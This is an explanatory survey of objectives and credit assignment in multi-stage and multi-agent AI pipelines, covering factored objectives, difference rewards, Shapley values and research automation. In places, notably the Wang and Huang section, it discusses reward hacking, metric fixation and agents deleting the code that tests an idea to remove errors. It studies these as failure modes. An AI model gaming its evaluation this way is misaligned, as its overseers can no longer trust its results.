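# Objectives, feedback and coordination in multi-stage and multi-agent AI pipelines

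## How an AI pipeline is built and what each part is asked to do

An AI pipeline is a system in which several components handle a task in stages, each using what earlier ones produced. A component is any part with its own input and output, such as a language model with a prompt, a program that runs code, a search tool that fetches documents (a retriever), or a checker that accepts or rejects work. A chatbot that looks things up in company files before answering is a small pipeline. One model call turns the user's question into a search query, a retriever returns matching passages, and another model call uses them to write the answer. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe a much larger pipeline, FARS, which ran for 228 hours without a break and produced 100 research papers.

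The system objective is the measure of how good the pipeline's final result is, which here means whether the answer is correct. Each component also has a local objective, the measure used to train, tune or judge that component alone. The two can differ even in the chatbot. Its engineers may have trained the retriever to find passages that resemble the query, but a passage can resemble the query without containing the answer.

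Developers can give a component a local objective by training its weights against a reward, choosing the prompt that scored best on test questions, or writing the goal into the prompt. A later check also sets an objective. If code must run without errors to reach the next stage, the coding component has to produce code that does so, regardless of the instructions in its prompt.

A gate is a check that work must pass before the next stage may use it. In a handoff, one component passes work, information and constraints to the next. In a feedback loop, one component scores or criticises a result and another revises it in response. The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and it can be either ordinary program code or a model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a developers' guide from December 2024, draws its main distinction between workflows, in which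 code written in advance fixes the path, and agents, in which the language model directs its own process and decides which tools to use.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model, and divides the harness's work into six jobs. For an agent that writes experiment code, the harness selects the log output that reaches the model, assembles the prompt, decides when to retry or stop, executes the commands the model proposes, saves files and checkpoints, and runs the tests and permission checks. An agent with its own harness can also be one component of a larger pipeline, so what counts as a component depends on the level of description.

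### The pipeline as a graph

Researchers who tune pipelines automatically describe them as directed graphs. Components are the nodes, and an arrow from one to another means that the output of one becomes input to the other. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, found the notation in this literature inconsistent and proposed a common one. Component $i$ computes

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i)$$

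where $X_i$ is everything the component receives, $Y_i$ is its output, $f_i$ is the operation (a model call, a search, a run of some code) and $\Theta_i$ stands for its settings. Some settings are numbers, such as a model's weights or the temperature that controls how random its output is. Others are text, chiefly the prompt. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, also count the choice of model and other hyperparameters among the settings.

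The last node delivers the final answer, and a metric $\mu$ scores it, usually with the help of some reference information $m$ such as a correct answer. For a pipeline $\Phi$ and sample tasks $q_1$ to $q_N$, tuning means solving

$$\max_{\Phi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mu(\Phi(q_n), m_n)$$

This formula does not include the intermediate outputs $Y_i$. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer, the score is equally low whether the retriever fetched the wrong passages or the answering model misread the right ones. Neural network training handles this problem by using derivatives to pass an error signal back through every layer. A search engine or a code interpreter has no usable derivative, so that method can't be used on the pipeline as a whole.

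This is one reason to give components scores of their own. A local reward function, as Wu and colleagues define it, takes a component's input and output and returns a number. The definition doesn't require that number to agree with $\mu$, so designers have to build in agreement or test for it. The strict form of agreement is a factored objective, which rises exactly when a change to the component, with the others held fixed, raises the system objective.

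### Loops and graphs chosen at run time

In the simplest graph, the arrows never lead back, and each component runs at most once per task. Lee and colleagues let each arrow be switched on or off depending on the state of the run so far. A fixed design can then send an easy question straight to the answering model and a hard one through a search. If the active arrows lead back to a component that has already run, the graph has a loop. Debates between models and repeated searches need loops. To rule loops out, a designer can have the system record which components have run and block any arrow that leads back to one.

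Loops change what a component's objective means because the component acts several times, often on a revised version of its own earlier work, while the final score covers all of its turns together. A loop also needs a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds. If the loop stops once an evaluator's score is high enough, that score becomes the working objective of every component in the loop.

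The graph may also vary from run to run. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reusable template from the realized graph (the structure a particular run used) and the trace (the record of what happened in that run). They call a system static if its designers fixed all the structure in the template. An instruction to retry once after a failed search is still static, because somebody wrote that branch beforehand. A dynamic system activates parts of a larger graph to suit the input, generates a new graph before it starts, or edits the graph as results come in. Yue and colleagues note that this flexibility makes credit assignment (working out how much each component contributed) harder and increases the need for explicit limits on spending. Their general objective therefore subtracts a cost penalty from the quality score.

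In a dynamic pipeline, a model may also write the local objectives. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that reads a user's question, creates subagents to search in parallel, and starts more if their findings leave gaps. The lead agent, not an engineer, writes the subagents' objectives during the run. When it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations. Anthropic's engineers found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. When the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple queries.

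### A research pipeline, stage by stage

Automated research combines all these parts in one system. For example, a pipeline might look for a better way to train an image classifier when some of its training labels are wrong. It would read the literature, form a hypothesis, run experiments, analyze the results, write a paper and review it. Each stage has an obvious measure of success.

| Stage | What it hands on | Plausible local objective | What a high score leaves open |
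|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | A summary of earlier work | Share of relevant papers found | Whether the summary is faithful to them |
| Hypothesis | An idea and a plan to test it | Novelty rating | Whether the idea is true |
| Experiment | Code and logged results | Code that runs without errors | Whether the code tests the idea |
| Analysis | Claims, tables and plots | Gain in accuracy over a baseline | Whether the idea caused the gain |
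| Paper | A manuscript | Reviewer score | Whether the text matches the logs |
| Review | Scores and criticisms | Agreement with past human decisions | Whether the finding holds up |

The table is simplified, but real systems come close to it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a pipeline that does machine-learning research from idea to finished manuscript. It generates ideas, checks them against a database of publications and discards those too similar to existing work. It then runs experiments in four steps: a first working version, tuning, the main research plan, and ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time to see what that part contributed). Each step after the first starts from the best-performing code of the previous one. The system keeps notes in the style of a lab journal and writes the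 paper from its notes and plots. An automated reviewer then produces five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Yamada and colleagues validated this reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers at past conferences.

The gaps in the right-hand column occur in practice. Kong and colleagues report that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that ideas that looked promising can weaken once somebody implements them. The research process they describe also has loops, since a reviewer's criticism may lead to another experiment.

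The pipeline as a whole is meant to produce a true and useful finding. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar goal through five criteria for judging automated research: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (whether one can trace a claim back to its evidence). Most of these can't be measured when the run ends. Establishing validity may take an independent replication, and impact can take years. The pipeline therefore has to work with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, and the automated reviewer's score is the natural candidate. However, a stage's local objective may not track this score, and the score may not track whether the finding is true.

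How bad this is depends on the research question. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 100 research tasks from published papers. Thirty have an explicit target, such as a number that human researchers had reached. In the other 70, nothing in the environment shows whether the agent is getting closer. The image-classifier task is nearer the easy end because accuracy on correctly labelled test images is simple to compute, but a gain in accuracy does not establish that the proposed idea produced it.

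### From modular systems to agent teams

Engineers were building AI systems out of separate parts well before language models could follow instructions. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examines a system that captioned photographs in three stages. One component detected what was in the picture, another generated sentences, and a third ranked them. The developers had trained each component separately for its own problem. The study had crowdworkers correct the output of individual components to see how each correction affected the captions. Because the components depended on one another so closely, it was hard to tell which one had caused a bad caption.

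The term "compound AI system" dates from 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues defined it in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* as a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components. They argued that the best results increasingly came from such systems rather than from single models. One of their examples was AlphaCode 2, Google's entry for programming contests, which generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and then filtered them. Their argument was partly about cost. In their hypothetical example, tripling a model's training budget would raise the share of contest problems it solves from 30% to 35%, while sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. Compound systems were already common. Colleagues of some of the writers at the software company Databricks found that 60% of language-model applications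 used retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps.

These systems have never had a settled name. Lee and colleagues list "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs" as overlapping terms. "Compound AI" was still in use in June 2026, when *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) split the design problem into how to arrange the components and which model and settings to choose for each. By then much of the attention had moved to agents. Guo and colleagues trace the shift from wording prompts, to workflows that control what information reaches the model, to harnesses that check results and recover from errors, and most recently to training that builds such behavior into the model itself, and they note that all four approaches remain in use. Agent teams are also now used outside the laboratory.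 *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (September 2026) reports on a research loop that its developers extended to three agents after running it in production.

### Objectives, design and the model

A research pipeline can do badly because one of its components is weak. It is more puzzling when a component does well by its own measure and the pipeline's result gets worse. Reports from 2026 suggest that this happens in practice. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) lists "Visible objectives become bad objectives" as a failure mode and warns that a pipeline can finish a paper on weak or corrupted evidence. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* lists "metric fixation" among five failure modes, although it was a problem only where several criteria mattered at once. Wu and colleagues offer a more ordinary mechanism, in which an upstream component may lack information about which inputs work well for the components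 after it. The evidence first has to settle how mismatched objectives cause failures and what share of failures they cause.

It also has to settle how much a pipeline's design matters compared with the model inside it. If newer models remove most failures by themselves, careful work on objectives and handoffs will not stay useful for long. Some findings suggest this could happen. Yamada and colleagues found that the papers from The AI Scientist scored higher as the underlying models improved. Fei and colleagues saw the same failure patterns in all eight combinations of model and harness they tested, and concluded that the deficit lies in the model. But no model ran under more than one harness, which weakens their evidence, and they left open whether better orchestration could make up for the deficit. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, judge orchestration and feedback design to be as important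 as model scale, while Guo and colleagues attribute performance to the combination of model and harness, not to either one alone.

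## Why a better component can make a worse system

Suppose the engineers of the company chatbot are choosing between two retrievers. Retriever A finds the needed evidence for 90% of questions but returns 40 documents each time. The answering model, or reader, has to pick the evidence out of all that text, and when the evidence is there it answers correctly 60% of the time. Retriever B finds the evidence for only 80% of questions, but it returns 8 documents, and the reader then gets 85% right. If the reader can't answer without the evidence, the two systems score

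$$0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.54 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68$$

A common local objective for retrievers is recall, here the share of questions for which the retriever finds the evidence. Engineers who chose a retriever by recall would install A and get 14 fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

Because the system score is the product of recall and the reader's accuracy, a gain in recall helps only if it is proportionally larger than the loss in accuracy. Moving from B to A raises recall by an eighth but cuts the reader's accuracy by nearly 30%. The choice also depends on the reader. If the reader handled 40 documents as well as 8, its accuracy would be 85% with either retriever, and A would give the higher system score, 0.765 compared with 0.68.

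Those numbers are invented, but real retrievers can do worse than B or even A. *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require reasoning about time, compared a Llama 3 model answering from memory with the same model using various retrievers. The model scored 77.3 out of 100 from memory, and every retriever lowered its score. Giving it the correct documents raised the score to 80.5, so it could use good evidence. The paper suggests that documents covering only part of the relevant period may have misled the model.

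### Factored objectives

Recall fails in the chatbot because it is not factored. The term comes from work at NASA in the late 1990s on systems of many learning agents with little central control. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave the formal definition. Let $z$ describe what all the components do, $G(z)$ the system objective and $g_i(z)$ the local objective of component $i$. The system is factored if, for every component $i$,

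$$g_i(z') \ge g_i(z) \iff G(z') \ge G(z)$$

whenever $z$ and $z'$ differ only in component $i$. In the chatbot, the engineers changed only the retriever. The reader's accuracy fell because its input changed, so recall went up while $G$ went down, which the definition rules out.

With a factored objective, improving one component by its own measure can't harm the system as long as the other components stay the same. Tumer and Wolpert pointed out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003) that a system that no single change can improve may still improve if several components change together. For example, the chatbot scores 0.68 with retriever B and the original reader. Switching to retriever A lowers the score to 0.54, and switching to the reader that copes with long inputs leaves it at 0.68, because B never sends a long input. Making both switches raises the score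 to 0.765, but an engineer who tested them separately would reject both.

Alternatively, a designer can divide the system score among the components so that their shares add up to the total, but a component may then raise its own share while lowering the total. Wolpert and colleagues tested this method on a variant of a standard puzzle about a crowded bar. Each week, 168 simulated agents each choose one of seven nights to visit. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which peaks at six visitors, and the visitors split that value equally. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. But an agent that leaves the crowd for a six-person night raises its own reward from almost nothing to 0.31 and lowers the value of that night from 2.21 to 2.18. As the agents learned, they spread evenly over the week. In a typical run the total reward averaged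 3.25, when about 13 was possible.

Giving every agent the whole system score as its reward fixes this, since $g_i = G$ is factored by definition. But this reward is hard to learn from because it depends mostly on what the other 167 agents did. An agent that chooses well in a week when the others choose badly still gets a low reward. These agents reached the best arrangement only after 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents needed with a difference reward, which is the system score minus the score the system would have had without the agent's choice. The shared score worked well in the bar experiments when there were few agents, so a pipeline of three or four components may be able to use it if its developers can run the whole pipeline enough times.

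### What the local measure leaves out

A local objective may fail to be factored because it ignores something the next stage needs. Large platforms such as YouTube and Pinterest recommend items in two steps. Fast, simple models (nominators) each propose candidates from their own pool of items, and a slower, more accurate ranker chooses among them. Engineers often train the nominators separately to predict how much users will like each item, but the ranker only needs each nominator to find the best item in its pool.

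*On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which these two goals conflict. Three items have true values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The first nominator always proposes the first item because its pool contains nothing else. The second nominator chooses between the other two, but it uses only some of the items' features, so its prediction for the third item is always the negative of its prediction for the first item.

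If engineers fit the second nominator to data on all three items, the fit balances its errors across them and predicts 0.375 for the third item and 0.5 for the second. The nominator therefore proposes the second item, and the best one never reaches the ranker. If they fit it only to the items in its own pool, it predicts both correctly and proposes the third item, which is worth 1. This makes the system better, even though the nominator's squared error over all three items doubles from 0.78 to 1.56.

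More data would not help, because the fit converges to the same wrong values. Training the nominator only on its own pool does not always fix the problem either. In a second example with four items, a nominator trained this way proposes the worst item in its pool, while one trained on all the data proposes the best.

Hron and colleagues chose the pools in these examples to expose the problem, and engineers can usually choose better ones. When the researchers let the system learn how to divide the items, recommendations on Amazon product data improved in most settings. The study also shows that weak components can make a good system. About 10% of the items in one test were correct answers, so ten nominators picking at random from separate pools would give the ranker at least one correct item about 65% of the time.

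Retrieval for language models has a similar gap. Search engines traditionally rank documents by relevance, which suits a person scanning a list. A model that writes a report needs documents that together cover every point, and a fifth relevant document that repeats the first four adds nothing. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, ran 15 retrieval set-ups through four report-writing pipelines and measured how many of the required facts reached the final text with a proper citation. On complex requests, the relevance score of the retrieved documents barely correlated with this result (−0.02 to 0.14). A score that rewards new facts and discounts repeated ones correlated more strongly (0.26 to 0.56). On shorter questions, which a single good document can often answer, the difference between the two scores was small.

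The advantage of the coverage score is less clear when the aim is to choose a retriever for general use. When Samuel and colleagues averaged over all requests, relevance predicted the results of the simplest pipeline about as well as coverage did (0.85 against 0.81). In a pipeline that searches repeatedly, even coverage predicted the results only weakly (0.29). That pipeline can write new queries to fill the gaps a poor retriever leaves, so its results depend less on the retriever.

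Rankings also reverse in other retrieval tasks. In *Preference-Guided Refactored Tuning for Retrieval Augmented Code Generation* (2024), the retriever with the best retrieval scores on every dataset led to the least accurate code on one of them. In *mmRAG* (2025), a benchmark covering text, tables and knowledge graphs, one retriever was more accurate than another but led to worse answers, although retrieval accuracy and answer quality generally rose together. A component's own score is therefore useful evidence, but not enough to decide between close competitors.

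### When optimization pulls a proxy away from its target

An incomplete measure can work well until somebody optimizes it. For example, among ordinary answers, the longer ones may be more helpful. If developers reward length, the model learns to pad its answers, and length stops being a sign of quality.

Economists worked out a version of this problem for employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes argued that teachers would drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer chooses how strongly to reward the measured one. If the measurement is exact, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

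$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, which comes from the agent's cost of effort, is how much unmeasured effort is lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose each extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour from other teaching, and an hour of other teaching is worth twice as much as an hour of test preparation. The best reward for test scores is then zero, even if the tests are perfectly accurate and the skills they measure are valuable. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the fraction is negative and the reward should be larger than $B_1$.

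Holmstrom and Milgrom also advised giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A pipeline designer can similarly assign one component to write code that must pass tests and a separate one to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. In a simple case, two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one. An even split of effort maximizes their combined value. If the agent's behavior depends half on the evaluation and half on the true goal, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality. Compared with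 an even split, that quality rises by 26%, but the combined value falls by 5%.

They concluded that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation rather than a bug that developers can fix. That conclusion rests on the assumption that effort on one quality never improves another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) instead models outputs whose qualities interact, and compares these interactions to those between an employee's tasks. In a research pipeline, improving one quality seems likely to help another in some cases and harm it in others. An experiment has to run before it can test anything, so removing errors helps at first. Later, the quickest way to remove an error may be to delete the code that tests the idea.

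Wang and Huang also argued that the problem grows with the number of tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the evaluation budget along with the number of tools would cover a smaller share of the pairs. The argument is strongest for an agent that combines its tools freely. In a fixed chain, where each component feeds only the next, each added component adds only one handoff.

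The comparison with employees holds where a limited budget, such as the text a model may generate per task, has to serve both measured and unmeasured qualities. It is weaker on motives, because employees have their own preferences and may dislike effort and risk, so an employer can only add incentives on top. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) notes that artificial agents have no such "organic" utility, which leaves the designer free to choose the entire objective. A factored objective is therefore realistic for AI components, though it rarely is for staff.

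But a fixed wage works in the economic model because people will do some work without extra pay and willingly follow the employer's priorities. A component trained from scratch on one score has no equivalent tendency. A general language model following a prompt is closer to the salaried teacher, because it will usually attempt parts of a task that nobody scores.

A component with fixed settings does not change its behavior just because someone starts measuring it. Its output can shift toward what is measured when developers retrain it, choose among versions of it, or put it in a loop that revises work until the score rises. Developers can also inspect an automated measure more closely than an employer can inspect a manager's judgment. Wang and Huang proposed calculating in advance which qualities a reward model overvalues, although someone must first list the qualities and decide how much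 each one matters.

### Changes that upset the other components

Even an improvement to a component that should help the next stage can do damage if the rest of the system has adapted to the component's old faults. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose one model's estimates are always 10% too high, and a second model has learned to discount them. If engineers correct the first model without retraining the second, the second will keep discounting estimates that are now accurate.

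Models also depend on each other when their predictions are averaged. The average works well when the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the average worse if its remaining mistakes resemble the others'. Sculley and colleagues also warned about small models that engineers add to correct the output of an existing one. After several layers of corrections, a system can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse. They drew on experience at Google and did not measure how often this happens.

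Retraining everything downstream after a component improves may not stop the system from getting worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a driving system where one model estimates depth from a pair of cameras and other models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. A different training objective reduced the depth model's test error from 1.28 to 1.21. But even after retraining, average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one car detector and from 34.42 to 27.64 for a pedestrian detector with the same design.

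The likely reasons differed for cars and pedestrians. The new depth model was better at close range but worse far away, where most cars are, so the depth measure had missed the long-range accuracy the car detector needed. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 meters, where the new depth estimates were better, but the detector's training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When the researchers trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model scored 34.20, compared with 30.53 for the old one. That returned this detector to about its original score, while a second design finished above its original score, at 46.14 compared with 43.02.

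In a system that learns while in use, a better component can also cut off the feedback that another one needs. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three items worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. One nominator can propose only the 0.5 item, while a second, untrained nominator chooses between the other two. The second nominator favors items whose estimated values are uncertain, to learn about them. A fully trained ranker already rates the 0.25 item below the 0.5 item, so whenever the second nominator proposes the 0.25 item, the ranker picks the 0.5 item. The second nominator therefore never gets feedback on the 0.25 item, so its estimate stays uncertain and it keeps proposing that item, usually instead of the 0.75 item. In simulations, training the ranker more beforehand made the system worse. Passing the ranker's estimates back to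 the nominators solved the problem, and a better-trained ranker then improved the system.

In pipelines built on language models, the effect of changing a component also depends on the components around it. *Re:CAP* (2026), a method for finding what a retrieval pipeline has missed, includes a component that writes probing questions. On one dataset, a more elaborate version of this component raised recall by 1.1 percentage points with a retriever that combines several search methods. With a retriever that only matches keywords, it lowered recall by 5.4 points, apparently because its questions were narrower and covered too little. On another dataset, it helped with both retrievers.

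Testing each change separately does not fully protect a system. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) studied a detector of fake medical images that improves itself in rounds during deployment. In one configuration, a single round admitted seven changes that were each safe individually but together reversed the balance between the detector's two kinds of error. It then recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds did not fix the problem.

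## Assigning credit and blame to components

The simplest way to turn a pipeline's final score into a signal for each component is to give every component the full score. This shared reward is factored but hard to learn from, as the slow progress in the bar experiments showed. Much of the research on credit assignment aims to find less noisy rewards that stay tied to the system score.

### Learnability and difference rewards

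Wolpert and colleagues traced the slow learning to low learnability. Learnability is how far a component's reward depends on its own action rather than on the actions of the others. If $z_i$ is the action of component $i$, $z_{-i}$ the actions of all the others and $g_i$ the component's reward, it equals

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{z_i}\, g_i \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{z_{-i}}\, g_i \rVert}$$

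The numerator measures how strongly the reward responds to a small change in the component's own action, and the denominator measures how strongly it responds to changes in the other components' actions. Suppose the system score is the sum of 100 independent contributions, each of which varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. A component that adds 1 to its own contribution raises the shared score by 1, but the other 99 contributions vary with a combined standard deviation of about 10. It would take hundreds of runs to distinguish the improvement from chance.

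A difference reward cuts this noise by subtracting a term $b_i$ that component $i$ cannot affect:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - b_i(z_{-i})$$

If component $i$ switches to another action and the others do not change, $b_i$ has the same value before and after. The change in the reward is then exactly the change in $G$:

$$D_i(z') - D_i(z) = G(z') - G(z)$$

The reward is therefore factored for any choice of $b_i$. The noise falls only if $b_i$ tracks the variation that the other components cause, so that subtracting $b_i$ cancels it. In the sum of 100 contributions, subtracting the other 99 leaves only the component's own contribution.

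The "wonderful life" version subtracts the score the system would have had with a fixed default $c_i$ in place of the component's action:

$$G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

The wonderful life version is named after the Frank Capra film because its subtracted term describes a world in which the component never existed. Tumer and Wolpert's "aristocrat" version instead subtracts the average score over all the actions the component might have taken. Under mild approximations, no other difference reward has higher learnability. But the average can take a lot of computation, while the wonderful life version needs only one extra evaluation.

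In the bar problem, the default action is to stay at home. An equal split rewards an agent for moving from the crowded night to a six-person one, but its difference reward for the move is −0.03, the loss to the system. The agent can compute this reward from the attendance on its own night alone. Wolpert and colleagues estimated the difference reward's learnability at about 11 times that of the shared reward.

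Agent-specific rewards help more in larger systems. Tumer and Wolpert had up to 1,000 agents each decide whether to include one faulty measuring device in an average, so that the devices' errors would cancel. Agents with the shared reward had difficulty learning. Those with the aristocrat reward did best, and their lead over a simple search grew with the number of devices, up to a factor of twenty. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested the wonderful life reward on packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, with one agent per item. After 200 steps, 72% of runs with this reward were within one bin of the best value, compared with none under a shared reward.

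### Replacing one output at a time

Suppose three language-model agents produce a joint answer that scores 0.7. An evaluator reruns the task three times, each time replacing one agent's output with a default.

| Agent | Shared reward | Score with the default | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

A shared reward would reinforce all three agents equally, even though the team would have done better with a default in place of the third agent's work. The first agent may have got zero because it did nothing useful, or because it found a key document that the second agent found too. Two agents that duplicate each other's work can both get zero even if the team would fail if both copies were removed. The three rewards add up to 0.1, while the team's score is 0.7, so they are not shares of the score.

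Every default keeps the difference reward factored, but some leave it as noisy as the shared reward. If the default for the chatbot's retriever is to return no documents, the score without the retriever is zero, so its difference reward equals the shared reward. The same is true of any stage whose absence stops the pipeline. A typical output, such as the documents an older retriever returned, makes a better default. In Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's simulation of people choosing three of four music formats, a default of choosing all four worked much better than a default of choosing none, perhaps because it was closer to what the agents normally did.

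The meaning of "the others held fixed" is also less obvious in a pipeline, because replacing one stage's output changes what later stages produce. If a default replaces the literature summary in a research pipeline, the hypothesis and experiments that follow will also change. The evaluator has to keep the later stages' settings fixed and rerun them on the new input. A difference reward for an early stage can therefore take nearly as much compute as a second full run, while one for the last stage takes little.

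### Shapley values

Replacing one component at a time misses faults that mask each other. Suppose stages A and B of a pipeline are both broken and the system scores 0.2. Fixing either stage alone leaves the score at 0.2, so each repair looks worthless, but fixing both raises it to 0.8. Starting from the repaired system overstates the repairs' total effect instead. Undoing either repair lowers the score by 0.6, so the two appear to contribute 1.2 in total, when together they raised the score by only 0.6.

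The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, averages over the possible starting points. Take every order in which the $n$ components could be added or repaired, record how much each one raises the score when its turn comes, and average:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \,\big]$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of components before $i$ in a particular order, and $v$ is the system's score with only a given set of components in place. If A comes first, A is credited with 0 and B with 0.6. If B comes first, the amounts are reversed. Each stage's Shapley value is 0.3, and the two values sum to the full gain of 0.6.

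Shapley values divide a result fairly, but they are unreliable for deciding which changes to keep. In the earlier chatbot, a new retriever and a new reader raised the score only when used together. The new reader's Shapley value is about 0.11, and the new retriever's is −0.03. An engineer who kept only the changes with positive values would reject the new retriever, even though the best system needs it.

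Calculating them exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the score of every combination of components, which means 4 scores for two components and 1,024 for ten. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) judged this too computationally demanding for language models that produce long texts, so in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* they removed one agent at a time instead. They acknowledged that single removal can give biased credit when agents interact strongly.

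### Training teams of language models

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling outputs, scoring them and making the better ones more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), runs the same task several times and compares each run with the group. If a run earns reward $R$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

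$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. When a team shares the reward, every output in a successful run becomes more likely, including those that contributed nothing. This allows free riding, in which an agent receives reward for its teammates' work.

Li and colleagues studied this in a team of two models that solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's solo score. This is a wonderful life reward in which the Thinker's default action is to write nothing. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker earns nothing. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward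 combines the team's result with its solo result.

Subtracting the solo score does not bias training as long as that score does not depend on what the Thinker wrote in the current run. Li and colleagues proved this with essentially the same argument used to show that difference rewards are factored. Subtracting the score can also reduce noise if it is a good baseline, but a poor baseline can add noise.

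CCPO's gains over a shared reward were modest. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems similar to the training data, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher for all four models tested with GRPO. Across all five test sets, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. Some of the larger differences come from small tests. On one set of 40 problems, one model rose from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not match the computing budgets, although CCPO needs extra runs and checks.

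They also removed the Thinker after training to see whether the Solver had learned to ignore it. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they reported, so the Thinker contributed only a little. When most of a team's score comes from one member, assigning credit more accurately to the other can't raise the score much.

SEPO, a method that needs less compute, has the two models rate themselves and each other. These ratings can move the reward only a limited amount from the verified result, so a wrong answer still counts as a failure. SEPO matched or beat the shared reward in many of the tests, but Li and colleagues warned that such ratings can be noisy or exploitable.

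#### Credit from branching runs

Another approach holds the component's output fixed and varies the steps that follow. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*, trained a pipeline that answers questions about long conversations. A builder extracts facts from the conversation, a summarizer condenses them, and a responder uses both to answer. During training, their system, TreeMem, samples several sets of facts, several summaries of each set and several answers from each summary. An output's credit is the average score of the answers that descend from it.

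For example, suppose one set of facts leads to two summaries, and each summary leads to two answers. If both answers from the first summary are right and only one from the second is, the summaries score 1 and 0.5, and the set of facts scores their average, 0.75. A builder that did good work loses less credit when a single responder misreads its output, because the right answers from other branches also count.

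Mao and colleagues compared this with a shared reward and with hand-made local objectives, such as how much of the relevant evidence the builder had kept. They used two families of models and three lengths of conversation. Averaged over these six settings, accuracy was 47% without training, 61% with the hand-made objectives, 63% with the shared reward and 71% with TreeMem. Adding the hand-made objectives to the shared reward gave 64%. Designing a sensible measure for each role thus took more work than paying everyone for the final answer and did no better on average. (Optimas avoids hand-made measures in another way, by learning a local reward for each component.)

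The cause of TreeMem's gain is a little less certain, because its builder also received a penalty for long outputs, which may have helped separately. The builder's reward is close to an aristocrat reward, since training compares each set of facts with other sets from the same conversation. The summarizer's training compares summaries of different sets of facts, so a good summary of poor facts can still look bad. Comparing only summaries of the same facts would remove that noise.

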